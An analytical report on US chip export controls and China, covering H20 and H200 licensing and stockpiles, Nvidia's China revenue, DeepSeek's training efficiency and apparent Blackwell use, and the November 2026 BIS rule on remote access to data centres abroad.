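The US government granted the first H200 licence in February 2026. By May it had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. But in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, Kress said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

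### H200s wait in Hong Kong

China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, decides on each purchase separately. In July 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

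The first substantial deliveries followed in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Their American licences allowed up to 100,000 per company, but Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity for them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million would need 350 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

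By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together, they can do as much arithmetic as four million H20s. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

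The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that its licences cover "small amounts". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Assuming an H200 costs about $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips, which is consistent with the report that several companies received 10,000 each. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sales to China, so it or its partners probably still own them. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000.

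Nvidia's accounts suggest that it thought its surplus H200s still had some value. In the six months to July 2026, the first half of its 2027 financial year, it took a charge of only $0.4 billion for these chips and related purchase commitments. Unlike the H20, the H200 was never specific to China, so Nvidia may have expected to sell the leftover chips in other countries.

On 17 November 2026, Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had included none in its forecast for the following quarter. This covered both the H20 and the H200, which are Hopper chips. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and he returned on 23 November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it would be permanent. Beijing's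 restrictions are an obvious possible cause, but Washington had announced tighter rules on Chinese access to computing power a day earlier, and Nvidia also had political troubles there.

The $2.4 billion was a small loss for Nvidia. The company earned $107.6 billion from data centres that quarter, so the licensed chips made up about 2% of the total. In the spring of 2025, the H20's share had been about 12%.

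### Why each government blocked or allowed the chips

The US government's reasons have changed with each decision. It imposed the April 2025 requirement because it considered the H20 a military risk. In July, officials presented sales of the same chip as a concession in a trade negotiation. According to Geopolitechs, they also argued that the H20 was a downgraded product and that selling it would hold back Huawei. The Huawei argument is hard to reconcile with keeping the chip out of China three months earlier.

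Trump emphasised the government's share of the proceeds from H200 sales. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales raises at most $600 million, which is negligible in the federal budget. The security conditions on the licences show that BIS still saw some risk in the chip. But a government whose main aim was to limit Chinese computing power would not have licensed the H200, because it removes nearly all of the training disadvantage that the original TPP limit was supposed to impose.

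China's government has been less open about its reasons. When Washington approved the H20 in July 2025, a Foreign Ministry spokesman declined to comment on Nvidia and repeated China's opposition to the "politicization, instrumentalization, and weaponization" of technology and trade. In August, Chinese officials questioned whether Nvidia's chips were safe to use. Gordon attributes this concern to American discussions of building back doors and remote "kill switches" into chips to combat smuggling. Nvidia strongly denies that its products contain either.

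Reuters attributes the H200 restrictions to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. The planning agency and the industry ministry did not answer its questions, so the explanation is not official, but it fits the reported policy. Beijing has reportedly allowed some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. It wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, which would create demand for them where they can compete more easily.

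The same policy may explain why the H20 sold so badly. Its main attraction was inference, where Chinese chip companies were best placed to replace it. Chinese designers had released their own inference chips while Washington blocked the H20. According to Geopolitechs, most people in the industry still considered the H20 the best choice for inference in July 2025, and Huang was confident that it would sell well. These predictions largely left out the effect of official pressure.

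Chinese companies wanted more H200s than they could get, even after Washington had allowed them to buy more, so a lack of demand does not seem to explain that chip's poor sales. By the end of October 2026, one of Reuters' sources reported, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Kress did mention competition, though, and some buyers may have preferred Chinese chips once these had improved.

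Beijing's restrictions complicate both sides of the American debate over export controls. From August 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell some chips to China, but Beijing held back most of the sales. Critics of the controls often assume that Chinese companies would buy the chips if the United States allowed it. But Beijing had a good reason to avoid depending on the next chip Washington permitted, because in April 2025 Washington had shown that it could cut off a chip overnight, including orders Nvidia had already accepted. China had wanted its own chip industry long before then, and the sales figures are not enough to establish how much the American restrictions strengthened that ambition.

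### Did Nvidia's market share fall to zero?

In his October 2025 interview with Citadel Securities, Huang said that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Yet Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2025 at 55%. Its analyst Sigrid Wang used the figure to argue that Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200 altogether (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*).

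The two figures cover different periods. Huang was describing Nvidia's position at the time of the interview, and he was right about advanced data-centre chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold essentially none of these in China in the quarter to October. Hutong's figure covers the whole year, including the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold before the April ban.

Timing alone probably doesn't account for the difference. If Nvidia had 95% of the market until 9 April 2025 and nothing afterwards, and companies bought chips at a steady rate, its share for the year would be about 26%. For that share to reach 55%, companies would have had to make 58% of the year's purchases in the first fourteen weeks. Some may well have stocked up because they expected a ban, but 58% is a lot to buy in that time. Huang also didn't date his 95% figure. If he meant the years before the first controls,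 Nvidia's share may already have been lower by early 2025, which would make the difference even harder to explain by timing.

Hutong's figure therefore probably includes other Nvidia products, such as less powerful cards that need no licence, or chips that reached China unofficially. A count of chips instead of money would also raise Nvidia's share if it sold many cheap cards. Nvidia's accounts show that it never left China entirely:

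| Quarter ending | H20 and H200 sales in China | Revenue from all customers based in China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9.7 billion |
| July 2025 | none | $4.0 billion |
| April 2026 | none reported | $4.6 billion |
| July 2026 | less than $0.9 billion | $7.9 billion |

The last column covers everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for games, and assigns revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered. Some of the equipment may be in other countries, and the column leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought through Taiwanese server makers. It can't be used to calculate a market share for AI chips. But Nvidia was not "100% out of China" even in a quarter when it sold no H20s there, because it still had $4 billion of revenue from Chinese customers.

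Nvidia's share may also recover without the H20 or H200. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list prices the orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly three times Nvidia's revenue from all Chinese customers in the first half of its financial year.

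## DeepSeek, a leading lab working under the restrictions

DeepSeek has trained competitive models on a few thousand Nvidia chips, and both supporters and critics of the export controls cite it as an example. Most of its savings came from methods that any lab would want, and only part of its engineering was a response to the slower chips that the rules allowed China to buy. It appears to have trained its newest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. According to a leaked transcript, its founder told investors in 2026 that Chinese AI trailed American AI mainly because it lacked computing power.

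Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026) dates High-Flyer's AI division to 2019. Before the first export rule, the fund bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, the predecessor to the H100. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, then R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. The company said its free assistant cost a fraction of what existing services did, and the launch set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

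### The $5.6 million training run

The best-known figure about DeepSeek is the $5.6 million cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying the hours the company's chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
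| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s, so the total training time comes to 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

A rough check shows that the hours are believable. Training takes about six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses on it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token:

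- Operations needed: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24
- Operations possible at full speed: 2,664,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

The second line uses the H800's 16-bit speed, which is the same as the H100's. DeepSeek would have needed to reach 35% of that speed, which is normal for a large cluster. It did much of the work in a faster 8-bit format, which makes the claim even more plausible. So DeepSeek didn't need a larger, secret cluster to train V3, though this doesn't show how many chips it owned in total.

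The dollar figure is much less informative. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and hardware purchases. If an H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million before servers and cables, eleven times the published figure. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't include that model's training.

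The $5.6 million is roughly what another company would have paid to repeat the final run if it already had DeepSeek's design, code and data. Comparing that figure with an American company's whole research budget makes DeepSeek's work look far cheaper than it was.

### How V3 got more out of each chip

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, or "experts". For each token, each of these layers scores its experts and runs the eight with the highest scores, plus one more that always runs. A conventional model of the same size would use every parameter for every token and need 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek's cluster pre-trained V3 in 54 days and would have taken 2.7 years to pre-train the conventional model. This comparison overstates the saving, because the conventional model would probably have been better than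 V3, and a smaller one could have matched it.

The experts sit on different chips, so if the model uses a few experts too often, the chips holding the others are underused. DeepSeek adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises the bonus of underused ones.

Compressed attention memory mainly helps inference. As a model generates text, it stores numbers about every earlier token and reuses them to avoid processing the whole text again. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the rest when it needs them. The original attention design would store 32,768 in a model with V3's dimensions, but many other models had already reduced this by sharing entries. A common version of that approach would store 2,048, about 3.6 times as many as V3. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3's 61 layers need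 about 7 gigabytes, compared with 25 under the sharing approach, which leaves room on the chip to serve more customers.

DeepSeek also trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than 16-bit ones. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so stretching the scale to fit a single extreme value can make ordinary values indistinguishable. DeepSeek limited this loss of precision by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, so its code moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept the parts of the model most sensitive to low precision, including attention, in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

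Splitting the model into experts created a delay, because each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In V3's training, this travel would have taken about as long as the calculation, so the chips would have sat idle half the time. DeepSeek addressed this with DualPipe, a schedule that feeds batches of text through the model from both ends, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while the data for another is travelling.

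DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between servers. Each server holds eight chips, connected by links that carry 160 gigabytes a second, while the links between servers carry 50. DeepSeek sent each token's data to at most four servers, and only once to each. The faster internal links then distributed the data among the chips. DeepSeek wrote some of the code for this in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips. Moving the data occupied 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores, or about 15%, which were then unavailable for the training calculations.

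### Which savings did the restrictions force?

To comply with the October 2022 rule, Nvidia kept the H800 as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, counting both directions. (The 160 gigabytes a second that DeepSeek reports is the usable speed in one direction.) If the restrictions forced DeepSeek to adopt any of V3's methods, those should be the ones that deal with slow links.

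Using only a fraction of the model's parameters for each token, compressing the attention memory and training in 8-bit arithmetic all reduce the computation or memory needed. The H800 had as much of both as the H100, so these three methods don't compensate for the export chip's limits. A lab with unlimited H100s would still want them, because it could train a larger model or serve more customers with the same hardware. Google researchers had used the first method to train very large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, before the chip rules, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers.

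The restrictions only partly explain why DeepSeek used DualPipe to overlap communication with computation. The slowest links in its cluster, those between servers, were no slower than in many H100 clusters, so an American lab training V3 would also have wanted something like DualPipe. But the links inside each server were slower than in H100 servers, which made communication delays worse and gave DeepSeek fewer ways to reduce them. They also hamper tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single multiplication across several chips, which must constantly exchange results. DeepSeek saved enough memory elsewhere to do without it.

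*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next main model, includes a formula for how fast a chip's links need to be. If data transfer overlaps well with computation, one gigabyte a second is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations a second that the chip performs. An H800 at its 8-bit peak of about 1,980 trillion would need around 320 gigabytes a second, twice what its internal links deliver, though the H100's links would be fast enough. At 35% of peak, the H800 would need only about 113 gigabytes a second, which its links can deliver. The formula applies to V4's largest version, and traffic between servers is more constrained on both chips. Still, the result fits the American government's conclusion in 2023 that limits on connection speed had barely reduced what these chips could train.

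### V4 and its Blackwell chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a large version (Pro) and a small one (Flash).

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Operations in pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
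| Likely chip generation | Hopper | Blackwell | Blackwell |
| Number of chips | 2,048 (disclosed) | 1,000–1,500 (estimate) | 2,000–2,500 (estimate) |

The operation counts come from the same rule of thumb as before. DeepSeek continued its efficiency work in V4, mainly for long texts. The model merges the stored numbers for neighbouring tokens into single entries, and in some layers it uses only the most relevant entries. It keeps the latest tokens uncompressed because they usually matter most. With a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the attention memory of V3.2, an improved version of V3, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters.

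DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800 chips. The most detailed evidence about the chips used to train V4 comes from outside the company, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an Unemployment Labs analysis that Will DePue published in November 2026. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before they train it, and the exact pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes those numbers but leaves faint traces of them. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of starting conditions for ones that would reproduce the traces in published models.

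V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four chips belong to the Blackwell generation. V3 correctly matched the older Hopper generation. A search of this size is expected to produce a match of about 8 standard deviations by chance, while the strongest matches for the six Chinese models that DePue linked to Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

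This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting values on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that it also trained the model on them, since the company could have switched to another kind of chip afterward, though it would have had little reason to. It also doesn't show where the chips were. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which the rules still allowed in April 2026. The Straits Times has also relayed an allegation that DeepSeek used smuggled chips.

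V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as many operations as V3's, and would have lasted about 160 days on V3's cluster at the same rate. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H800 at 8 bits, so about the same number of Blackwells could finish in a little over two months. DeepSeek's better algorithms made V4 cheaper to run, but newer American hardware seems to account for most of the extra training DeepSeek could do. At the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs uses, V4-Pro's cluster would be worth between $140 million and $175 million.

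In V4, DeepSeek dropped one of V3's workarounds, a limit on how many servers a token may visit. Dropping it would make sense on GB200 systems, which connect many more chips by fast links, but DeepSeek also redesigned its scheduling, so the change doesn't prove anything about the hardware.

### What Liang has said about chip supply

Liang rarely speaks in public. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, he said that the bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. His fullest remarks since then come from a May 2026 meeting with investors, a transcript of which leaked that July. Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic. But Fortune (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, reports that DeepSeek suspended its next round of fundraising partly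 because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This reaction suggests that the transcript was not entirely invented.

*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that, according to the transcript, Liang put China six to 18 months behind the United States and blamed limited computing power, not a lack of talent. He also described a continuing reliance on Nvidia's chips. A founder raising money has an incentive to blame a shortage that money might fix. But in the translation published by The Low Down, he attributes the American lead in post-training mainly to high-quality labelled data and says that neither money nor chips determined how fast DeepSeek could catch up there.

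Liang has since told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected the first Huawei training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek's demand for chips is also growing. According to a report relayed by 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), the company was training a 2-trillion-parameter model that September and planned one with 8 trillion.

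DeepSeek's models already run on Huawei chips, but training a flagship model on them from the beginning would be a much larger step. The company plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the core training hardware for V5 in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the claim to unnamed industry sources cited by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that the companies are working together because DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs for its models and Huawei has no leading laboratory of its own to prove what its chips can do.

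### Did the shortage help DeepSeek or hold it back?

Critics of the controls see DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed, or even made Chinese labs more inventive. Daniel Hook, chief executive of Digital Science, took this view in the company's 2025 report on AI research. Ellis quotes him as saying that DeepSeek shows China's ability to "innovate around US chip restrictions" and "exemplifies China's technological independence".

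The claim about independence is wrong for the models that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips with Nvidia's programming tools, and apparently did the same with V4. The claim about innovation is more plausible. DeepSeek's engineers put unusual effort into details such as the traffic between chips, and Liang reportedly told investors that American labs don't develop the same skill at cutting costs "because they don't have to".

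DeepSeek had reasons to economise besides export controls. Until 2026 it had no outside investors, and Liang provided 40% of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) that it then raised, according to The Low Down. A company that funds itself and competes on price would want cheap training and inference even if it could buy any chip it liked. The controls may have strengthened that motive, but nobody can observe how DeepSeek would have developed without them.

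Supporters of the controls reply that V3 was trained on chips bought before the rules tightened. The dates are consistent with this, since Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until the October 2023 rule, and V3 appeared 14 months later. A cluster lasts for years, so V3 is better evidence of the weakness of the 2022 rule than of how well its replacement works. DeepSeek could also use High-Flyer's A100s.

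That reply is weaker for V4. Blackwell chips did not exist when the rules tightened, so DeepSeek must have gained access to them afterwards. If DePue's analysis is right, the restrictions did not stop a leading Chinese lab from training on the best American chips within about a year and a half of their arrival. The restrictions may still have limited how many DeepSeek could get. A company with a secure supply would have less reason to use Huawei chips for its next flagship model, since nobody has yet shown that they can train one that large.

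Efficiency also doesn't replace computing power, because a method that halves the cost of training does so for anyone who uses it, and DeepSeek publishes its methods. An American company with ten times as many chips can adopt them and still do ten times as much. DeepSeek gains a lasting advantage only where its rivals don't bother, as Liang says they don't, or where they can't match its engineering. The shortage could therefore have made DeepSeek more careful with each chip while still preventing some experiments and larger models. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to have similarly mixed effects, reducing access to chips in the short term but increasing the incentive to develop Chinese ones.

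### Can skilled researchers make up for missing chips?

Reportedly, none of the core contributors to R1 held a degree from outside China. Liang also studied in China, at Zhejiang University, and Tech Buzz China describes him as the only head of a major Chinese AI company who never worked in an American laboratory. The finding about R1 covers a small group and counts only degrees. In Stanford HAI's wider count of DeepSeek researchers, a large minority may have studied or worked abroad.

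Even with that qualification, DeepSeek shows that Chinese universities can supply nearly all the skill needed to build a model close to the best in the world. Keeping more Chinese graduates of American universities in the country could not have prevented R1, because the people who led the work had not studied in the United States.

The skill of DeepSeek's engineers made up for some missing chips. If moving data between chips would have left V3's cluster idle half the time, doing all of it while the chips were computing gained as much computing power as adding a second cluster of 2,048 H800s. But better scheduling can't get more out of a chip that is already busy all the time. Further savings have to come from new model designs, which themselves take chips to test.

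DeepSeek's researchers have also had to make up for a shortage of money. Liang reportedly said that the company couldn't afford high-quality labelled data on the American scale, and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. But he expected the industry's shortage of talent to pass within two or three years, as earlier shortages of web developers and server engineers had, because training people doesn't take long.

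## Chinese companies renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. By then, data centres abroad supplied about 30% of Chinese companies' computing power for AI. On 19 November, the United States began requiring a licence when a data centre abroad supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Within days, a Chinese developer dropped one large deal, and bankers soon paused work on another. The damage to Chinese models is still mostly a forecast, because data centres that already had Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

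### Why renting was lawful

US export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology, but when an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was outside its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not treat it as an export when a company let foreigners use a program on its American server, provided they could not download the program or obtain its code.

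BIS formed this view long before anyone trained large language models, and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 left it in place. But the 2023 rule required a licence for a Chinese company to own controlled chips abroad, so a foreign company usually owned the chips and rented them out. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions one such arrangement, reported by the New York Times, in which a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre of the Malaysian group YTL in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

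Training a model from another country is only slightly harder than training it locally. The chips in a cluster exchange huge amounts of data, but the engineers only need to send in their code and training text, watch the run, and copy out the trained parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A Chinese company could train a model on Blackwell chips abroad, bring the parameters home, and serve its customers from whatever chips it had in China.

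### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

The 30% figure comes from Sigrid Wang, the Hutong Research analyst, whom Kok and colleagues quote. They also give a projection that the Institute for Progress made before the new rule. It expected the computing power available to Chinese companies through data centres abroad to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. (An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whichever chips supply it.)

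The institute also estimated that chips abroad could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Combining these estimates gives a rough total for each year:

- End of 2026: 1 million ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3 million H100 equivalents, of which 2.3 million are in China
- End of 2027: 2.8 million ÷ 0.33 ≈ 8.5 million, of which 5.7 million are in China

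The first line combines figures from two organisations, which may not count the same chips. But the totals suggest that capacity inside China was also projected to more than double. If it did, Chinese companies could lose every chip they rent abroad and still have about 70% more computing power at the end of 2027 than they had in total a year earlier, though a third less than the institute had projected. The domestic forecast is also uncertain, because Nvidia has stopped delivering H200s to China.

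Losing 30% of computing power would probably reduce the ability to train new models by more than 30%, because the chips abroad include Blackwells, which are especially useful for large training runs and cannot legally enter China without a licence. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told the Associated Press that Chinese AI companies were "still heavily dependent on the most frontier Nvidia chips".

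### Which customers and services the rule covers

The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology. The accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

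BIS put the licence requirement on the chips that data centres rent out, rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant" volume of computing power. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by asking no questions. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

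A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Hong Kong or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts, but the Shanghai office of an American company does not. The same test applies to companies from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers indirect access, so customers cannot avoid it by using an intermediary.

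This part of the rule applies wherever the data centre is located, so it covers a German provider with a large Chinese customer as well as a Malaysian one. It also applies regardless of who assembled the servers. US export rules normally exempt foreign products with only a little American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

A data centre might also buy chips for local customers and later take on a Chinese one. BIS treats that change as a new transfer, so the owner or operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. Without this provision, a provider could avoid the licence requirement by waiting until its chips arrived to sign Chinese customers.

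The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could help Alibaba and ByteDance, whose shopping and video services depend on such programs. But the same chips can train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption needs to know what its customer is running.

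BIS will judge licence applications case by case. It has not announced a general policy of refusing them, though its stated aim is to "undermine" the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips.

### How large a cluster stays below the threshold

A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the combined total processing performance of the chips involved. Using the TPP figures for Nvidia's H100 and its newer GB300, the limit works out as follows:

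- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The limit is tighter for newer chips than it appears, because TPP overstates the GB300's performance advantage over the H100. In 8-bit training, 200 GB300s do roughly the work of 500 H100s.

| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest without a licence | 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
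| DeepSeek's V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro, if it used GB300s | 2,000–2,500 (estimate) | 120–150 million | 10–12.5 |
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 2024 | about 16,000 H100s | 253 million | 21 |

Even the cluster that Meta used in 2024 was more than twenty times the limit, and American companies have since built much bigger ones. At 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 385 days on 760 H100s, compared with 29 days on 10,000. The 760 H100s could repeat V3's pre-training in about five months. Matching V4-Pro's pre-training would take nearly two years on 200 GB300s, and the resulting model would be badly out of date by then.

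A developer could still use a cluster below the threshold to fine-tune existing models, run small experiments, or serve a finished model to customers. BIS lets an ordinary Chinese business rent some computing power abroad, but has made it very hard to train a flagship model there without a licence.

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers" to stop companies from avoiding the limit by splitting a cluster between several buildings. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites together, and to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

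A Chinese company could instead rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It could use the 7,000 chips for separate experiments or for inference, but could not easily combine them in one training run. The clusters would have to exchange data over long-distance connections, which are far slower than those inside a data centre, and joining them might make them "linked". The method would also be unwieldy on a national scale, because supplying a million H100 equivalents in portions of 760 would take more than 1,300 separate arrangements.

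### Existing services and the five countries

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". Because the chips are already in place, BIS's main leverage is the operator's need for the next generation of chips. Operators that expect to buy Nvidia chips for years have a strong reason to comply, while those content to keep their current chips until they wear out have less to lose.

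The deadline is for obtaining a licence, so a data centre that applies promptly could still have to suspend a service if BIS is slow to answer. Goods already in transit when the rule took effect get a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions.

Under the rule, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with buyers the rules exclude. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials.

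Companies with their headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need this country-based licence, provided the exporter reports the transaction. The exclusion does not free them from the limits on serving Chinese customers. The two parts combine as follows:

| Buyer and location of the chips | Intended customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Thai company, Thailand | Thai bank, 100 H100s | Yes, because of the country |
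| American company, Thailand | Thai bank, 100 H100s | No, but the exporter must report the sale |
| American company, Thailand | Chinese developer, 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
| German company, Germany | Chinese developer, 500 H100s | No |
| German company, Germany | Chinese developer, 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |

The country requirement makes the limit on Chinese customers easier to enforce in the places where BIS is most worried, because BIS can examine a purchase before the chips arrive. Refusing a licence then is simpler than finding out later who is using the chips. In most other countries, BIS has to rely much more on what sellers and operators know about their customers.

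### What happened in the first weeks

The rule first affected deals that were still under negotiation or awaiting funding. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At $70,000 per Blackwell chip, the price Unemployment Labs uses, the loan would pay for nearly 7,000 chips. If they were GB300s, that would be about 34 times the threshold. The lenders have not cancelled the loan and could return to it if BIS approves the project.

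Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank's investment bank, told the same reporters that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. If the suspensions apply to all of these customers, they will also affect companies that have no customers in China.

The Business Times reports that some data centre operators in Asia have already approached American clients to replace Chinese demand. It also cites a Liquid Compute index in which the price of renting an Nvidia B300, another Blackwell chip, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. Prices would be likely to fall if Chinese customers were leaving the market, but rental prices move for many reasons.

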